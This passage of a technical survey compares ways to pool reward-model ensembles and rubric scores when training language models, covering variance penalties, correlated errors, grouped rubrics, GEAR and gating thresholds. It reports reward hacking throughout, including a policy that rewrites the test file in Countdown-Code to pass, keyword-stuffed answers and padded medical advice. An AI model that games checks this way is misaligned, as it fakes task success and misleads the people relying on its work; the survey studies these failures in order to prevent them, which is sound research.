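Imagine an opponent who wants to make an answer look bad and may change how much each reward model counts. Giving model i a weight of qᵢ produces a weighted average of Σ qᵢrᵢ. The opponent pays for moving away from equal weights, at a price of κ times the KL divergence, so the pooled reward is

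min over q of [ Σ qᵢrᵢ + κ · KL(q ‖ equal weights) ]

The opponent does best by choosing weights proportional to exp(−rᵢ/κ), which favour the low scores. Let Z be the average of exp(−rᵢ/κ). Each weight then differs from an equal weight by a factor of exp(−rᵢ/κ)/Z, so the KL term comes to −Σ qᵢrᵢ − κ log Z. The weighted averages cancel, leaving

pooled reward = −κ · log(average of exp(−rᵢ/κ))

A large κ penalizes changes to the weights so heavily that the result is the average score, while a κ near zero barely penalizes them, so the result is the minimum score.

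The variance penalty appears when the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In that case, log Z equals −μ/κ + σ²/(2κ²), and the pooled reward is

μ − σ²/(2κ)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2κ). For other distributions it is only an approximation, which can go badly wrong. The example of eight scores at +1 and two at −1 has a variance of 0.64:

| κ | Weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
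|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 93% | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At κ = 0.1, the variance penalty gives the answer a lower reward than any of the ten models did, which reweighting the models cannot do. In this example, the problem starts once κ falls to 0.2, where λ is 2.5. A developer who uses a large λ can avoid it by computing the exact formula or by not letting the reward fall below the lowest model's reward.

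The variance penalty is also the same whether the unusual scores are high or low. The variance is 0.64 whether eight models give +1 and two give −1 or the reverse, so at κ = 0.5 the penalty subtracts 0.64 from the average in both cases. The exact formula subtracts 0.83 when the two unusual scores are low and 0.29 when they are high.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting κ equal to β, which would remove a parameter to tune. They acknowledge that the two parameters have different purposes, since β limits how far the policy moves and κ represents distrust of the reward models. With a β of 0.01, their suggestion gives a λ of 50, far above the 0.1 with which Coste and colleagues got good results. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments, so there is little reason yet to prefer their value to one tuned on held-out data.

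The variance is hard to estimate from only a few reward models. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles over the exact formula, which reacts strongly to a single low score when κ is small.

Penalizing uncertainty is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues start from a Bayesian model of good outputs and derive the same formula with both minus signs removed, which rewards uncertainty. At κ = 0.5, the example answer then scores 0.89 instead of −0.23. The argument for the pessimistic version is that training makes overrated outputs more common, so their errors do more damage, while underrated outputs become rarer.

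*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to get a distribution of scores, but lists several methods that need only one reward model. One puts a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer. Another trains the model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer. This variance reflects noise in people's preferences, so penalising it would discourage answers on which people disagree, even when the reward model has estimated the disagreement correctly.

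### Errors that every member shares

These rules work only on errors that differ between members. Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that members shared, even when their pretraining differed. After the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. A summarizer trained on human preferences doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the original post. A summarizer trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

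Their explanation is that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but not far from the training data. As the policy's outputs move away from that data, all the members can extrapolate the same pattern and err in the same direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such errors reduce the value of an ensemble. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The error of their average then has variance

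σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Independent errors would give σ²/J. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent ones that would do as well:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 5 reward models | 10 reward models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

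At a correlation of 0.6, going from five models to ten adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent judge. Five models with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to more independent judges than any number of models with a correlation of 0.6. This fits the advantage that Eisenstein and colleagues found for combining models with different pretraining, and it suggests spending a fixed budget on a few dissimilar models instead of many similar ones.

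Disagreement between the models does not reveal the problem. Split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The error that the models share does not appear in the second formula. Take five models whose errors each have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the expected disagreement is 0.80 and the average's error has a variance of 0.20. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the expected disagreement falls to 0.32, while the variance of the average's error rises to 0.68. A variance penalty would therefore penalize the correlated ensemble less, because its models disagree less, even though its average is less reliable.

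Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared error. If five models all score an answer 0.8, its true quality may be 0.8, or it may be 0.3 with every model overrating it by 0.5. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human check or an exact answer, or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

### What search can exploit

A small error variance can still matter when a policy has many chances to find an overrated output. Afrin and Shihab consider a search that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the average's error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

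√(2v · log K)

The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice that. The offset does not affect this loss because it doesn't change which answer is selected.

For a single model with an error variance of 1, the bound at K = 32 is 2.63. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 lower it to 2.17, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 2.04. Increasing K soon cancels this benefit, and with five models the bound is back at 2.63 once K reaches about 160. But the bound grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of K, so going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises it by 41%.

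These formulas only partly apply to reinforcement learning. The guarantee holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors satisfy the same assumptions at each step. A policy in training may violate those assumptions by moving to outputs where the reward models are less accurate.

Afrin and Shihab checked the theory on real reward models. One audit used three models built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and measured their errors against a separate reward model from the Llama family. With two different answer generators, panels of four counted as only 1.49 and 1.56 independent judges. Two DeBERTa models together counted as 1.09 to 1.16. Some of this apparent overlap may come from the Llama model, because any mistake it makes looks like an error that all the others share.

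The panel of four overstated the quality of the chosen answer much less than one DeBERTa model did. With 32 candidates, the overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The choices improved less, with the loss relative to the best candidate falling from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. The four-model panels also included stronger base models, so ensemble size may not explain the whole improvement.

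Another audit used grade-school maths problems, where exact answers provide the outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems with all 31 possible combinations of five reward models. With all five, the pooling rules chose a correct answer this often:

| Rule | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Average | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
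| Variance penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on error covariance | 10.8% |

Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. The gap between 10.0% and 10.8% comes from a single problem, so the audit gives no reason to prefer a more complicated rule to the average. Using all five models raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over using one, averaged across the five possible single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The generator was a small model that solved 3% of problems per attempt, and the differences between the rules might be clearer with a stronger one.

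### When a larger ensemble leads to the right policy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the policy obtained by pooling reward models converges to the optimal policy for the true reward if the models are right on average. They treat the models as independent draws from a training process, such as repeated runs with different seeds, and "right on average" means across all the runs the process could produce.

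Whether an error is shared therefore depends on which parts of the process vary. If every run starts from the same pretrained model, a mistake inherited from that model appears in every run, and averaging more runs will not remove it. If the pretrained models vary too, averaging can reduce the part of the mistake that depends on the pretraining seed. In both cases, an error in the human preference data remains.

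The gap shrinks slowly, at a rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. The general bound also contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With scores between −1 and 1, this is about 7 when β is 1 and almost 5 billion when β is 0.1. Real gaps may be far smaller than the bound, but at the low values of β common in practice, the theorem cannot be used to determine how many reward models are enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles in experiments.

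### Staying close to a trusted policy

When reward models share an error that their scores don't reveal, a developer can still limit how far the policy moves toward outputs where such errors are likely. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) do this without an ensemble in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the measured and true rewards have a known correlation on the reference policy's behaviour, then train the policy against the worst true reward that fits this assumption. The resulting objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference, more heavily when the correlation is weaker. This covers errors that no ensemble member would reveal, but only if the assumed correlation is right.

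Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy trained conservatively beforehand suffers more reward hacking later, which appears to challenge the idea that staying close to the reference policy is safer. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tried three values of DPO's own β, which keeps the policy near its reference. They then trained each version further on the average score of three smaller reward models and tracked its accuracy on maths problems.

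Their measure of hacking compares growth in the measured reward with growth in accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and adds up the periods when the measured reward is ahead:

| DPO β | Total hacking measure | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

This increase is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues report one run for each of only three settings, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. Changing β also changed the KL penalty in the later training phase, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conservative start.

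The measure behaves strangely. The gap was negative for most of the training, meaning accuracy had grown more than the measured reward, the opposite of reward hacking. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the formula divides by a starting value that can be close to zero. The total excludes these negative periods.

The proposed mechanism does not fit the results either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β reduces the variety (entropy) of the policy's outputs and so pushes the policy towards answers that the reward models score unreliably. But entropy was 0.81 to 0.82 in all three versions, and the most conservative one gained a little during later training. The derivation in the paper's appendix also concludes that entropy rises with β, which is the reverse of the proposition it is supposed to prove.

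The later training pooled the three reward models by averaging, so the experiment does not test the minimum or the variance penalty. A convincing test of the paradox would keep the later KL penalty fixed, repeat each setting with several seeds, and report the raw reward and accuracy alongside any combined measure.

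## Deciding whether one strength may make up for one failure

After pooling, a developer has one score for each requirement. Even if all the scores are correct, the aggregation rule still determines how much thoroughness counts when an answer gives the wrong advice. A weighted sum always counts the thoroughness score in full.

### What each criterion pays

Suppose a judge checks an answer against a rubric and gives criterion i a verdict sᵢ of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With positive weights wᵢ that add up to W, the weighted sum pays

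R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_m s_m)/W

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion i. The average reward is the same formula with pᵢ in place of sᵢ, so the marginal reward, meaning the gain per unit increase in pᵢ, is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = wᵢ/W

This share is fixed, regardless of how hard the criterion is or whether the answer meets any of the others. But the effort needed to raise pᵢ varies a lot, as the earlier contrast between a reminder to drink water and a decision about urgent care shows. Because the reward doesn't reflect this effort, the policy does best to earn the easy points first, and it still gets full credit for them when the answer gets the main decision wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise objects to weighted sums because good work on additional criteria can offset failures on essential ones.

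A joint requirement changes the rate. Put several criteria into group k, give the group their combined weight W_k, and pay it only if the answer meets all of them. If the verdicts are independent, the group contributes (W_k/W) times the product of its probabilities to the average reward, and so

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (W_k/W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

Each criterion now pays the whole group's share, multiplied by the probability that the rest of the group holds. Take a rubric of six equally weighted criteria, three of which form a group about urgent care:

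| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Marginal reward, sum | Marginal reward, joint requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision about urgent care | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.315 |
| List of warning signs | 0.7 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
| Reminder to drink water | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.070 |

Within a group, expected reward always rises fastest when the policy improves on the criterion it meets least often, which directs training towards the hardest criterion. The drawback is that expected reward rises very slowly when the policy rarely meets any of the criteria. If the policy had a 0.1 chance of meeting each of the three criteria, improving on any one of them would raise expected reward at a rate of only 0.005, about 3% of the rate under the sum.

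This is an argument about what the reward favours. It doesn't prove that a training algorithm will find the cheap points.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the argument by training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds, and each run used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight sampled answers per prompt and no KL penalty. One judge model supplied the training reward, and a different one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the trained models on two measures from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria. Coverage is the weighted share of prompt-specific criteria that an answer meets. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

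Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In a rerun with saved checkpoints, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. Two judge models given no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a consistent preference.

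One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. To meet one, a reply must give an emergency referral without being so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. To meet the other, it must seek the missing context or explain what to do in each likely situation.

### Changing only the aggregation

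The researchers then kept the criteria but changed how they combined them. In the simplest variant, they grouped the original criteria into joint requirements without rewording them. In another, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

Their own method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. This is a condition that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups:

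- recognising an emergency (59)
- possible causes (118)
- expected tests (36)
- clear communication (20)

An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent loses all 59 points of the emergency group. An answer that sends the user to hospital but omits the advice not to eat or drink also loses all 59, because the failure clause covers that too. A joint requirement makes sense only if missing its least important item justifies losing all the points.

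| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall judgement | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
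| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Grouping the same text recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the sum had lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Coverage also rose, so the policy did not simply learn less. Results were similar for the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, which scored 29.5 for appropriateness under the sum, 45.8 under ProRubric and 47.6 under one overall judgement.

Length alone explains little of this. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed duplicate and formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests, but this did not help either. If the original weights had been equal, the critical criteria would have carried only about 38% of the positive weight even after tripling, leaving most of the reward available from other criteria. Importance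 weights can also fail because reward gains are unequal. When Fan and colleagues replaced equal weights with the official importance weights on PointRubric's test set, ranking accuracy fell in four of ten settings and did not change in two.

A KL penalty restored appropriateness under the sum only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning:

| KL penalty β | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
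|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

ProRubric with β = 0.01 looks like the best compromise here because it kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and gained 3.9 points of coverage.

### Partial credit worked as well as pass or fail

The partial-credit variant is the most important result for choosing between hard and graded rules. In this variant, the judge gave each ProRubric group a grade from 0 to 3 instead of a pass or a fail. Appropriateness was 36.3, against 36.8 for the strict version, a negligible difference given that the three strict runs ranged from 34.5 to 39.8. A single overall judgement, which has no pass mark, scored 36.7. The improvement therefore came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and strictness added nothing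 measurable. The researchers do not claim that the strict rule is better.

How the judge gives partial credit matters, though. In this variant, the judge read each group's description and graded the answer on the group as a whole. Scoring each group by the weighted fraction of its criteria that an answer meets would reproduce the original sum exactly.

The strict version may also have been more lenient than its formula. The researchers asked the judge whether the whole group held instead of multiplying separate verdicts, and judges often accept part of a compound requirement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases where the training judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. Such leniency would make a pass-or-fail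 group behave more like partial credit, which may be one reason the two variants scored alike.

### What grouping left unsolved

Every ProRubric variant without a KL penalty stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to summing across groups, because extra material can still earn credit in another group. The single-group variant casts doubt on this explanation, since it has no other group to earn credit in, yet its appropriateness was 36.9 and its answers still averaged about 9,600 characters. Its lower coverage probably has a separate cause, since in about two thirds of its sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward.

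Mahmoud and colleagues had already found a similar reversal and attributed it to what rubrics leave out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical prompts with an accurate judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. They classified the criteria in such rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving out unwanted content. They ran one seed per setting and describe the evidence as correlational.

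The ProRubric experiments support both explanations. Regrouping the criteria recovered 8.9 points. Keeping the sum and adding one criterion recovered nearly as much, raising appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Under the new criterion, an answer had to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Some of the gain from this criterion may come from training on something close to the test, because it covers much the same thing as the physician criteria.

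For medical advice, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, made better use of these data than reinforcement learning did. It reached an appropriateness of 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a graduate-level science test by 12 points.

The effect of the sum also varied by subject. To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and adapting to the user's situation. The table gives the change from the untrained model:

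| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, using one overall judgement, and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2, so the advantage in science seems to depend on grouping and rewriting together. Many science criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy, and a model cannot satisfy them by mentioning the topic. The policy instead earned reward by adding correct but unrequested material. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. They also could not separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric, because the science rubrics had 7.5 criteria per question and the others had 27 to 32.

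Training on the sum worked slightly better on ResearchQA, which tests how much of a scientific literature an answer covers. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 after training on the sum and 61.1 after training with ProRubric. In a survey of methods, a missing item is a small loss that other items can make up for.

### Adding or multiplying

With only two or three scores, the simplest way to limit how much a high score can make up for a low one is to multiply them. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared multiplying with adding on two tasks. A program checked whether each output was correct (c = 1 or 0), and a second model, the discriminator, estimated the probability D that the output came from a set of example solutions rather than from the policy. The discriminator was trained alongside the policy so that it could learn to recognise the policy's new habits.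 The two rewards were c × D and c + D.

The choice of formula had little effect on fixing bugs in Python programs. The examples were human fixes, which usually make small changes, so the discriminator scored a patch higher the closer it stayed to the original program. That encouraged small edits under either formula.

In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target and return its solution with an unchanged test file. Because the training reward runs whichever test file the model returns, the model can pass by rewriting the test. After supervised fine-tuning, policies that Damani and colleagues trained on this check alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. Training on the product instead reduced cheating to 1%.

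Some invented values for D show why the sum is weaker:

| Output | c | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The policy solved about 20% of the puzzles at the start. At that rate, honest attempts average 0.70 under the sum, so cheating scores higher. Under the product, honest attempts average 0.10, five times the score for cheating.

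The sum could also score honest attempts above cheating if D had more than about 1.7 times the weight of correctness in this example. But it would then give a higher reward to wrong answers that merely resemble the examples. The product avoids this side effect and needs no extra parameter, provided the discriminator detects the cheating.

Two other comparisons favour multiplication. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trained vision-language models to decide whether a question needs reasoning, to reason well and to answer correctly. Multiplying the three scores gave 49.4 on a visual maths test, compared with 46.1 for averaging them. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that replacing a product with a sum lowered the overall accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter smart-home assistant by 4.62%. Both comparisons used equally weighted sums, and tuning the weights might have narrowed the gap. The log-sigmoid sum counts as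 multiplication here because it ranks outputs in the same order as a product of probabilities would.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

Requiring every criterion to be met, or multiplying the scores together, makes the credit for each criterion depend on all the others. Often the dependence runs only one way. For example, an answer can deserve credit for reading a blood test correctly even if it doesn't draw the right conclusion, but the conclusion deserves little credit if the reading is wrong.

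Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call the underlying problem false credit propagation. It occurs when a criterion adds a reward or penalty although the condition that makes it relevant is absent. This can happen even when every individual verdict is correct, so a better judge would not solve it.

Their method, GEAR, links criteria in a graph. A language model builds the graph from the prompt and rubric before training, and the same graph then applies to every answer to that prompt. Each link runs from a parent criterion to a child and has a retention factor λ, which is the share of the child's score that survives if the parent fails:

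- **Weak prerequisite, λ = 0.6.** Suggesting a muscle strain is the parent of recommending warm compresses.
- **Strong prerequisite, λ = 0.2.** Explaining that a potassium level is normal is the parent of concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause.
- **Activation, λ = 0.** Mentioning that the patient is pregnant is the parent of a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

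If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, GEAR works through the graph from parents to children and calculates an adjusted score

qᵢ = pᵢ × (product over parents j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ])

A criterion without parents keeps its original score. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with qᵢ in place of pᵢ. Setting every λ to 1 gives back the plain sum. Setting λ to 0 and rounding each parent to pass or fail gives a hard gate. For a child with a score of 0.9 and a single parent, the adjusted scores are:

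| Link | Parent scores 0.9 | Parent scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Activation | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The adjustment is smooth, so a small error by the judge has a small effect. If the parent's score moves from 0.45 to 0.55, the child's adjusted score rises from 0.50 to 0.58 when the prerequisite is strong. With a hard gate at 0.5, it would rise from 0 to 0.9.

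Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, using three seeds and changing only the aggregation. These are average scores over medical, writing and legal tasks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than allowing full compensation. In 300 human-labelled cases, the gate kept only 23% of the credit that child criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. The graph's links also mattered, because randomly rearranging them lowered the Qwen model's average to 65.6.

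Much of the gate's harm seems to come from rounding the parent's score. Lv and colleagues also tried raising each λ to the fourth power, which reduces 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.2 to 0.002. This suppresses children almost as strongly as a gate but keeps the parent's score continuous. With this change, the Qwen model averaged 68.0, which was worse than GEAR's default but better than the plain sum.

These results do not show whether GEAR prevents the kind of decline that ProRubric measured. The benchmark scores come from rubrics like those used in training, so they resemble the coverage score, which rose under the plain sum while appropriateness fell. Human raters provide some separate evidence for GEAR. They preferred its answers to the plain sum's in 72.9% of comparisons, excluding ties, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric.

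GEAR also depends on the right links. Two annotators checked 180 of them and found 91.7% valid, but Lv and colleagues did not measure how many links were missing. Even a plausible link can do harm. In the pregnancy example, an answer that never mentions the pregnancy could recommend an unsafe drug and avoid the penalty, because the failed parent switches the penalty off. Linking the penalty to the user's prompt, which states the pregnancy, would prevent this.

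## Setting a rejection threshold

Designing a gate means choosing a threshold and also what an output earns on each side of it. Published gates differ widely on both.

### Switching scores at a cut-off

An early example comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, with scores R_h and R_s between 0 and 1, and combined them as

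R = R_s if the prompt carries a safety tag or R_s < 0.15, otherwise R_h

The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. An answer below the cut-off is rewarded with its safety score instead of a fixed low value, so making an unsafe answer slightly safer still raises the reward.

The two scores never combine, though. Helpfulness has no effect on the reward for tagged prompts, and safety has no effect for other prompts once its score reaches 0.15. In the household chemicals example, all four answers have safety scores above 0.15. Without a tag, the answer with full detail (A) gets the highest reward, 0.95. With a tag, the two refusals tie at 1.00, so the reward doesn't favor the one that mentions a poison helpline.

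On Meta's safety test set, the cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it. That many misses would be hard to defend if the cut-off were the only safeguard, but here it is a backup meant to catch unsafe answers to prompts without a tag.

### A threshold on general quality

A gate can also protect helpfulness, when the main reward comes from something a program can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to obey constraints such as using a keyword at least five times. Training on the checks alone taught some policies to neglect the task. One answer to a maths problem about a flower shop consisted of the required keywords, repeated over and over in bold. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a general reward model's score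 S:

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > α

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ α

F = V if V ≤ 0

V is the reward from the constraint checks, and α is 7, roughly the reward model's average score over a large set of outputs. When V is 1, a good answer receives 2 and a poor one receives 0.5. An answer that fails the checks receives 0, however well it reads.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
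| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and quality threshold | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

IFEval and IFBench measure how well a model follows constraints, and IFBench uses constraints that do not appear in training. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality. Adding the threshold recovered most of the lost answer quality but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as slightly worse at following instructions, which understates that drop. The run with the threshold also sampled 8 answers per prompt instead of the usual 16, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference.

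A fixed α can fail to separate answers to the same prompt because the zero point of reward-model scores is arbitrary. If every answer to one prompt scores above 7, they all get the bonus, and GRPO treats them the same. Setting α to the average also puts it where scores are likely to be most concentrated, so a small error in S will often change the reward by 1.5.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Russian-language model for company use, keeps the formula but gives each prompt its own threshold. The threshold is the average reward-model score of eight answers to that prompt from a much larger model. The policy had also learned a shortcut. When a system instruction asked for an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE" and the user asked about allergy rates, the policy wrote the seven letters on separate lines and nothing else.

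On an 8-billion-parameter model, three sources for the threshold gave similar accuracy on a Russian version of IFEval: 0.802 with the larger model's answers, 0.793 with answers from the policy's own starting point, and 0.791 with reference answers. A plain length penalty gave a similar 0.794. The comparison did not include a fixed threshold, and the test measures how well answers follow constraints, whereas the threshold is meant to protect usefulness. The 32-billion-parameter version provides some evidence on usefulness. Its score rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on one test of open-ended answers and fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on another, so the new reward at least did not make usefulness collapse.

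*IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a stricter gate for the same problem. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every program check, every criterion judged by a language model, and a separate check that it does what the instruction intended. Otherwise it earns 0.

### Essential criteria and known mistakes

Rubrics allow gates on particular criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which covers questions about images, labels each criterion as essential or additional and pays

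reward = m_content · m_format · (weighted sum of the criterion scores)

The content mask m_content is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria score below 1. The format mask m_format is 0 for faults such as repetition loops or mixed languages.

That allowance is useful because errors add up across criteria. The paper's judge scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, even though rubrics averaged about three criteria. A gate that required full marks on every essential criterion would reject a good answer if the judge made a mistake on just one of them.

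The method rescales each criterion's scores within the group of sampled answers before it applies the gate. If the scores fall on both sides of the threshold, it rescales them to run from 0 to 1. If they all reach the threshold, it rescales them to run from 0.5 to 1. Whether an answer passes the gate therefore depends on the other answers in its group. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an answer scores 0.70 on an essential criterion. If the group's scores run from 0.50 to 1.00, the answer's score stays at 0.70. If the lowest score is 0.45 instead, the 0.70 becomes 0.45, and the answer receives no reward. A developer who wants a fixed standard should apply the gate to the original scores.

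The paper's ablations test the judge and leave the gate in place. The researchers built 1,000 faulty responses of four kinds and measured how often the judge credited a criterion wrongly:

| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | No final answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Also sees the image | 94.9% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
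| Also sees the correct values | 94.6% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No exact check by a program | 95.3% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely differs between versions. The version without a program check has the highest, but it wrongly credits more responses of every faulty kind. One question asked which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the response described a "main heat exchange vessel" without naming the boiler. The judge alone gave full credit, while the default version extracted no answer and gave none. The full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across three datasets, but the gate was only one of several changes.

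Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, put the gate on mistakes instead of requirements. Their rubrics list pitfalls, such as a common hallucination for that image, alongside criteria that earn credit:

reward = G · (0.5 · final answer correct + 0.5 · rubric score)

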